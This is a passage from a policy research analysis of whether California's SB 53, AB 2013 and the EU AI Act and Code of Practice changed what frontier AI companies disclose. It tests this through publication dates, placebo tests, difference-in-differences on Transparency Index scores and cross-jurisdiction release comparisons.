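| 31 March to 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2; OpenAI, version 2 (15 April) | New models | Probably model releases |
| August 2025 | xAI replaces its draft | EU duties begin; SB 53 pending | Unclear |
| 22 September 2025 | Google, version 3.0 | EU Code in July; SB 53 signed a week later | Unclear |
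| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic's compliance framework | SB 53 in 13 days | SB 53 |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI's new framework | SB 53 in two days | SB 53 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No deadline | Company's choice |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta, version 2 | New model the same day | Model release |
| 17 April 2026 | Google, version 3.1 | No deadline | Regular revision |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's compliance framework | EU enforcement in nine weeks | Probably the EU |
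| 30 June 2026 | xAI's next framework | EU enforcement in five weeks | EU |

The largest cluster of published frameworks came before the February 2025 summit in France. METR's list of published frameworks, dated 8 February, names eight companies, five of which were not in its comparison the previous August. These companies had promised at Seoul to publish by the summit. Meta described its framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, as "in line with" the Seoul commitments. SB 53 had no disclosure duties at the time. The EU's AI Act was already law and may have added some pressure, but its duties for these models were still six months away, so it doesn't explain why so many companies published around that date.

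SB 53 explains the dates of the two December documents better than any other explanation does. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. xAI (2025) followed eleven days later. No summit or EU deadline fell in those weeks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the day Anthropic published its plan, but that law would not take effect for another year.

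Google, OpenAI and Meta issued no new versions of their main frameworks that month, although the law covered them from the same day. Their existing documents may have been enough to comply. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, which the group considered legally binding under SB 53. The law can therefore change the legal status of a document whose text stays the same, and a study of publication dates would miss this.

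Google's September 2025 revision is harder to explain. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) attributed it to lessons from earlier versions, evolving best practices and work with outside experts, and named no law. Google has revised its framework at fairly regular intervals. The first two gaps between versions were 263 and 230 days. Adding their average, 247 days, to the September date predicts the next version for 27 May 2026, and Google published it 40 days earlier, in April. Since a forecast that ignores the law comes fairly close, the date of the April version is little evidence that any law prompted it.

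Meta published its second framework together with Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first model from Meta's new AI research unit. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework and a safety report on the model, saying that more capable AI needed stronger protections. The model's release explains the date but doesn't rule out an effect of SB 53. The law requires a report with each new model, so a company that releases nothing for a year has no occasion to respond to that requirement.

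OpenAI published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, 147 days after SB 53 took effect and 66 days before the European Commission could enforce the EU rules. This timing suggests that the EU rules were the more immediate reason. But the framework uses the same text to meet both sets of rules, so we can't tell from the date how much of it OpenAI would have written for either one alone. An analyst could try to find out by sorting its passages the way METR (2025) does in an annotated outline of a safety framework, which marks the elements that derive from the EU rules, from SB 53, and from neither.

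The framework that xAI (2026) published in June is better explained by EU rules than by California's SB 53. It came out half a year after SB 53 took effect, and xAI took its terminology from the EU Code.

A new version of a framework does not always disclose more. xAI's December framework allowed a model's release only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. In the June version, xAI promises "rigorous evaluations" in the section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, but gives no numerical limits there. On a chart of publication dates, both versions would look like responses to a deadline, even though the later one is less specific on this point.

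### Testing placebo dates

If a calendar lists enough legal events, almost any publication will seem to come shortly before one of them. The calendar above has 12 events with exact dates between 1 January 2025 and 2 August 2026. Together, those dates and the 30 days before each one cover 245 of the period's 579 days, so a company that published on a random day would have had a 42% chance of appearing to anticipate an event.

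The five companies in the framework table published 16 documents with exact dates in that period, including Anthropic's four smaller revisions. About seven would fall within these windows by chance, but only four did, so the calendar as a whole doesn't predict when companies publish. This doesn't contradict the evidence from December 2025, because most of the 12 events didn't require companies to do anything. The analyst should choose in advance the few dates on which a duty begins and test those.

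A narrower test counts how many of the five companies published a new or revised framework in the 14 days before SB 53 took effect. Two did, Anthropic and xAI. The test repeats the count for the 14 days before each placebo date, using the first day of every other month from October 2023 to August 2026.

| Dates tested | Number of dates | Dates with two or more companies publishing |
|---|---|---|
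| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| Placebo dates before 2026 | 27 | 0 |
| Placebo dates from February to August 2026 | 7 | 2 |

The two weeks before SB 53 took effect were unusual compared with the earlier placebo dates. But two companies also published in the two weeks before 1 May 2026 and again before 1 June. Whether those months are a fair comparison depends on why companies were revising their frameworks more often. If they were responding to faster technical progress, the later dates are good placebos and the December cluster is weaker evidence of SB 53's effect. If they were responding to SB 53 or the approaching EU deadline, the later dates are not valid placebos.

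Counting revisions before and after a law takes effect can mislead, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 27 months before SB 53 took effect and five times in the seven and a half months after. The rate rose about sixfold, and the rise seems to have started almost exactly when the law did. But Anthropic keeps this policy as a voluntary document, separate from the one it wrote for SB 53. The 2026 revisions included, by its own account, a complete rewrite, clearer definitions, new thresholds for dangerous abilities and rules on outside review, none of which followed from a date in the law.

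SB 53 might still have contributed indirectly. Once Anthropic had a separate document for its legal duties, changing the voluntary one may have carried less legal risk. This is a guess, and comparing dates cannot confirm it or rule it out.

### Companies that act early

Companies often respond before a law takes effect, as European companies did before the EU's sustainability reporting directive. Anticipation of this kind makes a comparison at the effective date too small. Suppose a law adds E items to what a company publishes, and the company adds them all k months early. An analyst compares the average for the m months before the effective date with the average for the m months after it. If nothing else changes and k is no larger than m:

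estimated effect = E × (1 − k/m)

A study might compare a company's average disclosures in the 12 months before and after a law takes effect. If the law's true effect is 4 items and the company acts three months early, the estimate is 3. If it acts six months early, the estimate is 2, and if it acts a full year early, the estimate is zero. Wiener announced SB 53's disclosure duties nearly six months before the law took effect, and the governor signed it three months before. This comparison would miss nearly half of the effect if companies had responded fully at the announcement, and a quarter if they had responded fully at the signing.

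The usual remedy is to end the "before" period earlier, in this case by mid-June 2025, and leave out the months until January 2026. But the EU published its Code and began to apply its duties during those months, so the wider comparison includes the EU's effect as well as California's. It is best to report both the narrower and the wider estimates. If the early responses, the EU rules and any other changes in those months all increased disclosure, SB 53's effect lies between the two. If companies would otherwise have been withdrawing information, it could be larger than both.

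A company may also delay a disclosure until it has studied the final law. If it had planned to publish a revised framework in October 2025 but waited until late December for this reason, the publication would look like a response to the deadline, even though the law had delayed it by two months. A study should therefore check whether companies published unusually little in the months before a deadline, as well as whether they published a lot just before it.

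### Laws that follow the practice

A legislature may also require a practice because companies have already adopted it. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the disclosure helped bring about the law. An analyst who noticed only that disclosure is common where the law requires it would wrongly conclude that the law caused the disclosure.

It is fairly clear that companies began publishing safety frameworks before the law required them. METR traces voluntary publication to September 2023, and 12 companies had published frameworks by March 2025, four months before SB 53 contained any duty to do so. When Senator Scott Wiener announced the duties, he said they would "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers". The companies' example evidently made the law easier to write, and perhaps easier to pass.

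Anticipation and reverse causation can both make disclosure rise before the law. Companies that anticipate a law should start disclosing once it looks likely, mainly if they expect it to cover them, and should adopt its particular terms. When the law follows the practice, the rise begins earlier and includes companies that the law will not cover, and legislators borrow the companies' terms. The first frameworks mostly fit reverse causation. Magic and Cohere, for instance, published frameworks although they are much smaller than the companies SB 53 was written for. Anthropic's compliance framework fits anticipation, since the company wrote it after the governor had signed the law.

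The first frameworks predate SB 53's disclosure duties, so those duties can't have caused them, but the general threat of regulation that companies already faced could have.

If a legislature acts while a practice is still spreading, a before-and-after comparison attributes to the law some adoption that would have happened anyway. Projecting the earlier trend forward corrects for this if the trend would have continued. The number of companies with frameworks had stopped growing well before SB 53 took effect, so there is little growth to project. It is still unclear whether companies would have kept and improved their frameworks without the law.

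### From a model's release to its system card

Measuring the delay between a model's release and its system card avoids some of these problems, because each release adds a data point. SB 53 also sets a clear maximum delay of zero days, because a developer must post its report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

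Before the law took effect, Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5, xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. These cases are well known because the documents were late or missing, so they are weak evidence of the typical delay in 2025. Comparing them with all releases in 2026 would exaggerate any improvement. A fair comparison covers every major release by the same companies before and after 1 January 2026, including those whose documents were published on time.

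The median delay is the best summary because it can include models that never received a card. Suppose that four of a company's five releases before the law received cards after 0, 0, 14 and 30 days, and the fifth never received one. The median is 14 days, but there is no meaningful average because the fifth model's delay has no end. Dropping that model would cut the median to 7 days and make the company look better because it failed to publish a card.

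Some companies already had little delay for the law to reduce. In April 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to continue publishing its safety reports alongside each new model. Anthropic also said it already released system cards at launch. If both companies kept to this, their median delay was already zero, and any effect of the law on punctuality should appear mainly at Google, xAI and Meta.

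Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 in April 2025, but it announced a safety report for Muse Spark on the day it introduced the model. Muse Spark was Meta's first new model in a year and its first after SB 53 took effect, so this change is what one would expect if the law worked. But Meta also had other reasons to be more careful, since a new research unit had built Muse Spark and Llama 4 had been poorly received. One release is not enough evidence to tell whether the law or these other reasons explain the change.

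More releases would help, but how much depends on the company's earlier record. A company that had been late on half its releases would be on time for five in a row by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 33% for a company that had been late on one in five.

A company can shorten the delay by publishing the card earlier or by releasing the model later, so even a clear fall in the delay would not by itself show that the law produced information sooner. Suppose a model is ready on 1 June and its card on 22 June. Without the law, the company releases the model at once and the delay is 21 days. With the law, it holds the model until 22 June and the delay is zero. The public gets the card on the same day in both cases, although the law does prevent three weeks in which people would have used the model without knowing its risks.

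The measured delay in disclosure also depends on what counts as a release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes full releases from "controlled deployments", which test a model on a limited share of users. The public report comes with the full release and covers Meta's findings from those earlier trials. Meta promises the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is looser than SB 53's rule. An analyst should measure the delay both from the first use by anyone outside the company and from general release. If only the second delay falls, the company may simply be giving more people access before it calls the model released.

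A model card published on time can still leave out important information. A company under time pressure could publish three pages on the day of release and add the test results a month later. The measured delay would fall to zero, but readers would wait as long as before for the results. The record therefore needs a separate date for each important item, such as the results of tests for biological risks, with the delay measured from the model's release to the first version of the card that contains the item.

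## Comparing companies and jurisdictions

Dates can link a publication to a deadline, but they are less useful for gradual changes, such as companies publishing more as their models become more dangerous. Companies outside the law would probably show a similar rise, which an analyst could measure and subtract from the rise at companies the law covers. Economists did this with thousands of restaurants in Los Angeles. It is much harder with about ten AI companies, most of which face several laws at once.

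### Difference-in-differences

The standard method for such comparisons is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the covered group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

estimate = (covered after − covered before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If the covered companies go from an average of 10 published items to 15 while the comparison companies go from 6 to 9, the estimated effect of the mandate is 5 − 3 = 2 items. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the mandate, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns what the covered companies would have done without the mandate. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable,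 though not proven.

To see how the estimate can go wrong, let E stand for the mandate's effect on a group, and T for the change that the group would have made anyway:

estimate = (E covered − E comparison) + (T covered − T comparison)

The second bracket is zero if the trends are parallel. The first bracket equals the effect on the covered companies only if the mandate has no effect on the others. Suppose the comparison companies in the example added one of their three items because they were copying the covered companies. The change that would have happened anyway is then 2 items, so the mandate's true effect is 3 items rather than the estimated 2. Such spillovers cause the comparison to underestimate the law's effect.

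### A test on the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index seems well suited to this method. Some of the companies it scores signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 and others did not, and nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. The scores below come from Wan and colleagues, except AI21 Labs' 2024 score, which AI21 published itself.

| Company | Signed the whole Code | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
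|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Yes | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | Yes | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Mistral | Yes | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | Yes | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | No | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Meta | No | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |

In a footnote, Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The five that signed the Code changed by an average of −12.8 points. Meta, which refused to sign, changed by −29. This gives:

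estimate = −12.8 − (−29) = +16.2

On a naive reading, signing the Code kept a company's score 16 points higher than it would otherwise have been, which is almost as much as the Index's overall average fell that year.

The true effect was probably close to zero. The companies and the Index team prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the EU published the Code on 10 July. Companies could still correct and extend their disclosures in August and September, so some effect is possible. But Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. The example therefore mainly shows how large an estimate the method can produce when there is almost no effect.

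A permutation test shows how easily chance could have produced the gap. If signing made no difference, any of the six companies could equally well have been the one that refused. The analyst therefore recalculates the estimate with each company in turn as the comparison, and the p-value is the share of these estimates that are at least as large as the real one. Researchers usually want a p-value of 5% or less, but with six companies the smallest possible is 1/6, or 17%, even if the gap were 80 points. The actual p-value is 2/6, because treating Mistral as the company that refused gives a larger gap of 25.8 points. A study with a single comparison company needs at least 20 companies in total to reach 5%.

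The choice of companies is also a problem. It includes only companies whose scores fell, which leaves out IBM and Writer, two signatories whose scores rose. It also omits AI21 Labs, a non-signatory whose score fell by 9 points. The table below shows the same calculation for different sets of companies.

| Companies included | Signatories' average change | Non-signatories' average change | Estimate | p-value |
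|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six listed | −12.8 | −29 | +16.2 | 2/6 (33%) |
| The six without Mistral | −6.75 | −29 | +22.25 | 1/5 (20%) |
| The six plus AI21 Labs | −12.8 | −19 | +6.2 | 8/21 (38%) |
| All nine scored in both years | −2.4 | −19 | +16.6 | 8/36 (22%) |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | +5 | −19 | +24 | 2/21 (10%) |

The nine-company estimate is the most defensible because it doesn't select companies by their results. It is close to the original 16.2 only by coincidence, because adding IBM and Writer raised the signatories' average by about 10 points and adding AI21 Labs raised the non-signatories' average by the same amount. The estimate would be 6.6 with AI21 Labs as the only comparison company and 26.6 with Meta as the only one.

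The analyst has to settle the list of companies before seeing the results, because dropping the signatory with the worst result afterwards will always raise the estimate. Here that signatory is Mistral, and there is a reasonable argument for leaving it out. In 2024 the Index scored Mistral 7B, an open model whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 it scored Medium 3, a closed one. Mistral's points for disclosing data, computing and other resources fell by 15, to zero. Changing from an open to a closed model is a business decision that the Code does not address.

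### The trends before the Code

Six of the companies also have scores from 2023, which can be used to check whether the two groups' scores moved together before the Code existed.

| Period | Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | AI21 Labs and Meta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | +13 | +28 | −15 |
| 2024 to 2025 | −6.75 | −19 | +12.25 |
| 2023 to 2025 | +6.25 | +9 | −2.75 |

In the first period, companies that later signed gained 15 points less than those that did not. Over the whole two years, the two groups changed by similar amounts, with a small difference in favor of the non-signatories. An analyst who started the comparison in 2023 would therefore conclude that signing had no effect or did slight harm.

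The result depends on the starting year because AI21 Labs and Meta had unusually high scores in 2024. They averaged 67.5, against 47 for the four signatories, so they had more points to lose when the Index made many of its indicators stricter. AI21 Labs had gained 50 points since 2023, the largest rise of any company according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It advertised this result to business customers as setting it apart from competitors, so it had a commercial reason to disclose more that year, and no mandate was involved.

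The new indicators would not affect the comparison if they had lowered both groups' scores by the same number of points. But Wan and colleagues observe that smaller companies tend to be more open about how they build their models, while the largest ones have the resources to write more policies. Changing the balance between these topics can widen the gap between two groups' scores even if no company changes what it publishes.

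The scores are also less independent than the permutation test assumes. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators in 2025, and Amazon and Google on 82. If companies in the same part of the industry copy each other or respond to the same pressures, these nine companies provide less information than nine independent ones would.

### Why companies sign

Companies chose whether to sign the Code, and their reasons for signing may also affect how much they disclose. A company that already plans to publish more gives up little by signing, which would make the Code look more effective than it is. A company with a poor record might sign to improve its standing with regulators, which would make the Code look less effective than it is. Both kinds seem to have signed. IBM, which has the highest score in the Index's history, signed the whole Code, and xAI, which tied for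 the lowest score in 2025, signed part of it.

Signatories of the Code, including xAI, scored an average of 11.2 points more than non-signatories in 2025. Most of that gap came from disclosures about how companies distribute their models and control their use, such as usage policies. The gap should have been largest on the matters the Code covers most directly, such as safety and training data, if the Code had caused it. A broad gap in usage policies seems more likely to reflect differences between the kinds of companies that signed and those that did not.

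Even a perfect comparison of signatories with non-signatories would not measure the effect of the EU's mandate, because the AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including non-signatories such as Meta. On a personal blog, Maynard collected the training data summaries that the Act requires and found ones from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Comparing Meta with the signatories would give an estimated effect of about zero for these summaries, even though the law may have caused all of them.

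### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are a flawed comparison group, even though they compete with American companies and answer mainly to a different government. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had a published safety framework, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had none. SB 53 did not create this gap, which existed before the bill contained any disclosure duties.

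Difference-in-differences accounts for this head start, but it cannot detect a retention effect with this comparison group. The five American companies all had frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect, and the three Chinese companies had none at either time, so the change in both groups is zero and so is the estimate. It would be zero even if all five American companies would have withdrawn their frameworks without the law. Because the Chinese companies never had frameworks to withdraw, they provide no evidence of how likely companies are to withdraw one.

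China also has its own AI rules, which combine binding laws, local regulations and voluntary technical standards. The institute explained them to its reviewers because Western expectations about public documentation don't fit Chinese companies well. It attributed the ratings of all three companies largely to this regulatory environment. If China changed its rules in 2026, Chinese disclosure could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to American companies, and the trends would no longer be parallel.

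SB 53 might cover Chinese developers that meet its thresholds and do enough business in California. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the law is not explicitly limited to developers based in California, and the state is likely to apply it to companies that sell AI products there.

The data are also thin. The Transparency Index first scored Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025, so they have no earlier scores to compare. The two companies received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, tied for the most among all 78 pairs of companies, so for most purposes they count as little more than one case.

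Chinese developers are more useful for thinking about what companies would disclose with no prospect of a Western mandate. They build advanced models and compete with American companies for many of the same users, yet none of the three has published a framework. This suggests that competition alone does not lead companies to publish one, and that American companies did so partly because of political pressure. This evidence is weak because the Chinese companies differ from the American ones in many other ways.

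### Mistral and the EU

Paris-based Mistral shows why a company's home country is a poor guide to the laws it faces. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of the nine companies it graded, behind DeepSeek, and contrasted this ranking with the EU's leading role in regulating AI safety. Mistral has not published a framework, although it signed the Seoul commitments and the whole Code of Practice.

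This does not show that the EU rules failed. They cover OpenAI as well as Mistral, so comparing European with American companies would not separate covered companies from uncovered ones. Mistral may also have given the AI Office unpublished documents, since the Code requires companies to publish at most a summary. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, two months before the European Commission could enforce the rules.

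But comparing Mistral with the leading American companies could help separate the effect of SB 53 from that of the EU rules, although one company with a different history cannot show which law mattered. Brookings did not name Mistral among the likely large frontier developers, so it may face only the EU rules, while the American companies face both. The American companies published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, while Mistral still had none. Assuming SB 53 doesn't cover Mistral, we would expect this difference if SB 53 was enough to make companies publish and the EU rules were not. However, the American companies were already publishing before either law's duties began, and Mistral was not.

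### Companies below the revenue threshold

Developers below SB 53's revenue threshold are another possible comparison group, but only for some disclosures. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, developers above and below this threshold must publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model, but only those above it must publish a safety framework. A smaller developer that trains models above the computing threshold is therefore a valid comparison for safety frameworks but not for transparency reports.

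There are probably very few such developers, because most companies that can afford to train at that scale have large revenues or a wealthy parent. Companies that train smaller models, such as AI21 Labs and probably Writer, are easier to find. But they sell mainly to businesses, which often want to know how a supplier built its model before they rely on it. In the 2025 Index, companies that focused on business customers scored more than twice as high on average as those that served both businesses and consumers. Between 2024 and 2025, before SB 53 was in force, Writer gained 16 points and OpenAI lost 14. If similar changes continued into 2026, a study that compared OpenAI with Writer would find that SB 53 had reduced disclosure.

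Smaller companies may also respond to the law, even though it does not cover them. Business customers who get used to reading safety reports from large developers may ask small ones for them too. Some small developers may expect to grow past the threshold, or expect it to fall. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists which companies to cover as one of the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

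### Documents that cross borders

Comparing places instead of companies runs into a more basic obstacle. Suppose that SB 53 leads a company to put a safety framework on its website. Readers in California could not see it before and can see it afterwards, so their access goes from 0 to 1. The same is true of readers in Texas, which has no such law:

estimate = (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0

The law caused the document to be published, but comparing jurisdictions shows no effect because the page is public everywhere. More states or more years of data would not help. The EU's training data summaries present the same problem. Maynard found them on the open web, where each company had posted its own in a format of its choosing, and someone in Texas can read them as easily as someone in Paris.

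SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Singer and colleagues point out. From 2027, New York will be even less suitable as a comparison for California, partly because of California's own law. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and mitigate risks. A large company can save effort by writing one document for several sets of rules, as OpenAI did for California and the EU.

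Confidential disclosures differ by place, which makes them the best suited to a comparison between jurisdictions. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services need not go to officials in Texas, and the EU's AI Office receives documents that the public never sees. An official with access to several governments' files could compare these disclosures, but outsiders, who have the most trouble counting them, cannot.

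### Delayed releases in Europe

Comparisons between places work better when a company can treat each place differently. For example, it can release a model in the United States in March and in Europe in May, or never release it in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (John Lidiard, Oleksandra Vereschak, Tom Gibbs and Markus Anderljung, GovAI, 2026) uses such differences to study how regulation affects access to AI. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares release dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States, then uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

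| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the model ranked most capable at the time | 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus's web app | None |

The study found 68 delays and non-releases, evidently counting a release twice if both places were affected. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a lack of computing power or language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes Lidiard making the same point about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

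This design avoids several of the problems with the Transparency Index. It compares the same model from the same company in different places, so differences between companies cancel out. The American release also shows that the model was ready, which is fairly direct evidence of what the company might have done in Europe under American rules. The design also covers hundreds of releases instead of nine companies, although the releases come from only four developers, and one company's legal policy can affect dozens of them.

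Including Britain makes the comparison more informative because American companies might release models at home first for commercial reasons, which would delay releases in both the EU and Britain. Britain's data protection laws are also much like the EU's, so the 4-point difference between the two places cannot come mainly from the text of the law. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the rules apply to language models. The 11% figure compares the EU with a country that lacks such rules, while the 4-point gap compares it with one that applies similar rules less strictly.

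Attributing causes is the weakest part, because it depends on public sources. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that happened because its product was not ready. The comparison also misses any effect that is the same in every country. If a company holds back a model everywhere until its European lawyers approve it, the measured delay between countries is zero.

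GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's duties for these models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe. Soon afterwards, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, so companies face legal constraints in the United States too.

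An analyst could adapt this design to study disclosure. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company offers in the EU. If a company published training data summaries for the models it released there but not for those it kept out, that would be good evidence that the Act caused the summaries. However, companies would still choose which models to keep out, perhaps because the training data raised legal problems that they also preferred not to describe. A larger problem is that almost no such models may exist. GovAI's data contain dozens of delayed or withheld releases, but none from the early months of 2026, when the duty to publish summaries was already in force.

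### Methods that need more companies

People often propose synthetic control when no single comparison group is suitable. This method combines several uncovered companies into a weighted average that matches the covered company's record before the law. If the two diverge when the law takes effect, the gap is the estimated effect. For the Code of Practice, an analyst would have to build a synthetic OpenAI out of AI21 Labs and Meta. Those two scored 75 and 60 on the Index in 2024, so no weighted average of them can match OpenAI's 49. Adding more companies might make a match possible, but the Index has only two editions from before the Code, and a weighted average could match two scores by luck.

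A threshold design compares companies just above a legal cutoff with companies just below it. A company with $510 million in revenue should be much like one with $490 million, except that SB 53 imposes more duties on the larger one. The design can work when hundreds of firms are close to the cutoff, but there are only a few large frontier developers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft have hundreds of times the required revenue.

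The computing thresholds are no easier to use. Only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index, IBM and Writer, disclosed how much computing their final training run took, so outsiders often have to guess which side of a threshold a model is on. The EU's lower threshold probably has more models near it, but CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, so a model below the threshold may still be covered. If the developers most eager to avoid disclosure deliberately stay just below a threshold, the law's effect will look larger than it was.

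## Comparing items the law requires with items it leaves out

Suitable comparison companies are scarce, but no law requires everything that a company could disclose, so a company can serve as its own comparison. An analyst takes the items that a law covers and similar items that it does not, and checks which changed more at the same company:

estimate = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

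This method is difference-in-differences, but it compares items instead of companies. Suppose a company publishes 4 covered items before a law takes effect and 8 afterwards, while a matching list of uncovered items goes from 5 to 6. Covered items rose by 4 and uncovered items by 1, so the law's estimated effect is 3 items. A new chief executive, a larger policy team or a scandal should affect both lists, so the subtraction removes their influence. The method can also separate the effect of AB 2013, California's training data law, from that of SB 53. Both laws took effect on the same day, but they cover different items.

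This comparison can detect a law's effect with only a few companies. If the law made no difference, a company would be about as likely to change more on the uncovered items as on the covered ones. The chance that five companies would all change more on the covered items would be one in 32, or 3%. By contrast, comparing five Code of Practice signatories with Meta could never have produced a p-value below 17%. However, the 3% figure holds only if the companies act independently, and they often copy each other.

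### When the comparison goes wrong

The comparison assumes that without the law, disclosure rates for the required and omitted items would have changed by the same amount. This is most believable when the items start with similar disclosure rates, cost about the same to publish and interest the same readers. If every company already publishes an item, its disclosure rate can't rise, so it is a poor match for an item that few companies publish.

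Legislators tend to require items that companies can accept and leave out items that companies resist. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, AB 2013 at first called for "a description" of training datasets. After industry groups objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and let companies give the number of data points in general ranges. The law leaves out the finer details because companies did not want to publish them. Disclosure of those details would probably have grown more slowly than disclosure of the required items even without the law, so comparing the two makes the law look more effective than it is.

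The comparison also fails if the law changes how many uncovered items a company discloses. The company might disclose fewer because it moves staff to covered items, or more because a team already writing a required report can add other facts with little extra work. In the invented example below, the law always leads the company to disclose three more covered items.

| What happens to uncovered items | Effect on covered items | Effect on uncovered items | Estimate | Effect on total disclosure |
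|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law does not affect them | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The company shifts effort away from them | +3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Openness spreads to them | +3 | +1 | 2 | 4 |

The estimate of the law's effect is highest where the public gains least, so an analyst should report the change in each list as well as the difference between them. It also helps to use two sets of uncovered items. The law is most likely to increase or reduce disclosure of items that the same staff prepare, or that belong in the same document, as the required ones. Items that another department handles are a better guide to what the company would have disclosed without the law.

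### Training data before and after the mandates

Training data is the best example so far because the leading developers had disclosed so little about it. Wan and colleagues found it to be one of the topics on which companies were most opaque in 2025, and did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics. They made this forecast of Y(without) before most of the documents described below existed. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) adds that developers used to be more open, but became secretive to gain an advantage over rivals and avoid legal liability. The trend without a law was therefore probably flat or falling.

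Two mandates changed this. Goodwin's law firm alert *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that AB 2013 lists 12 topics developers must address, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and when they collected the data. The law applies to companies of any size. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template. This duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it began, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

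Companies responded quickly to California's AB 2013, although the law sets no penalty of its own. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documentation by 1 January 2026. Inflection AI, a much smaller developer, dated its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) ten days earlier. Two weeks into January, another law firm, Goodwin, discussed only the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and remarked on the lack of any from other developers. Google's was easy to miss because it was part of a statement on the company's general transparency site that also covered Search and YouTube.

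The EU summaries took much longer to appear.

| Date of the count | Summaries found | Large developers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Microsoft, for its Phi models |
| Mid-2026 | 11 models | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | The same, and Amazon and Nvidia |

The January figure is from the same three researchers' *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), and the mid-2026 figure is from Maynard. The last two figures are from *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and the running list *GPAI Training Transparency*, both by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Some searches were more thorough than others, so better searching may explain part of the rise.

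In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues still found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the Commission's inability to enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the company put on the EU market on 11 December 2025, and gives its last update as 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI may have posted an earlier version, but the pattern suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered more to the largest developers than the duty alone.

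### Newer models and older ones

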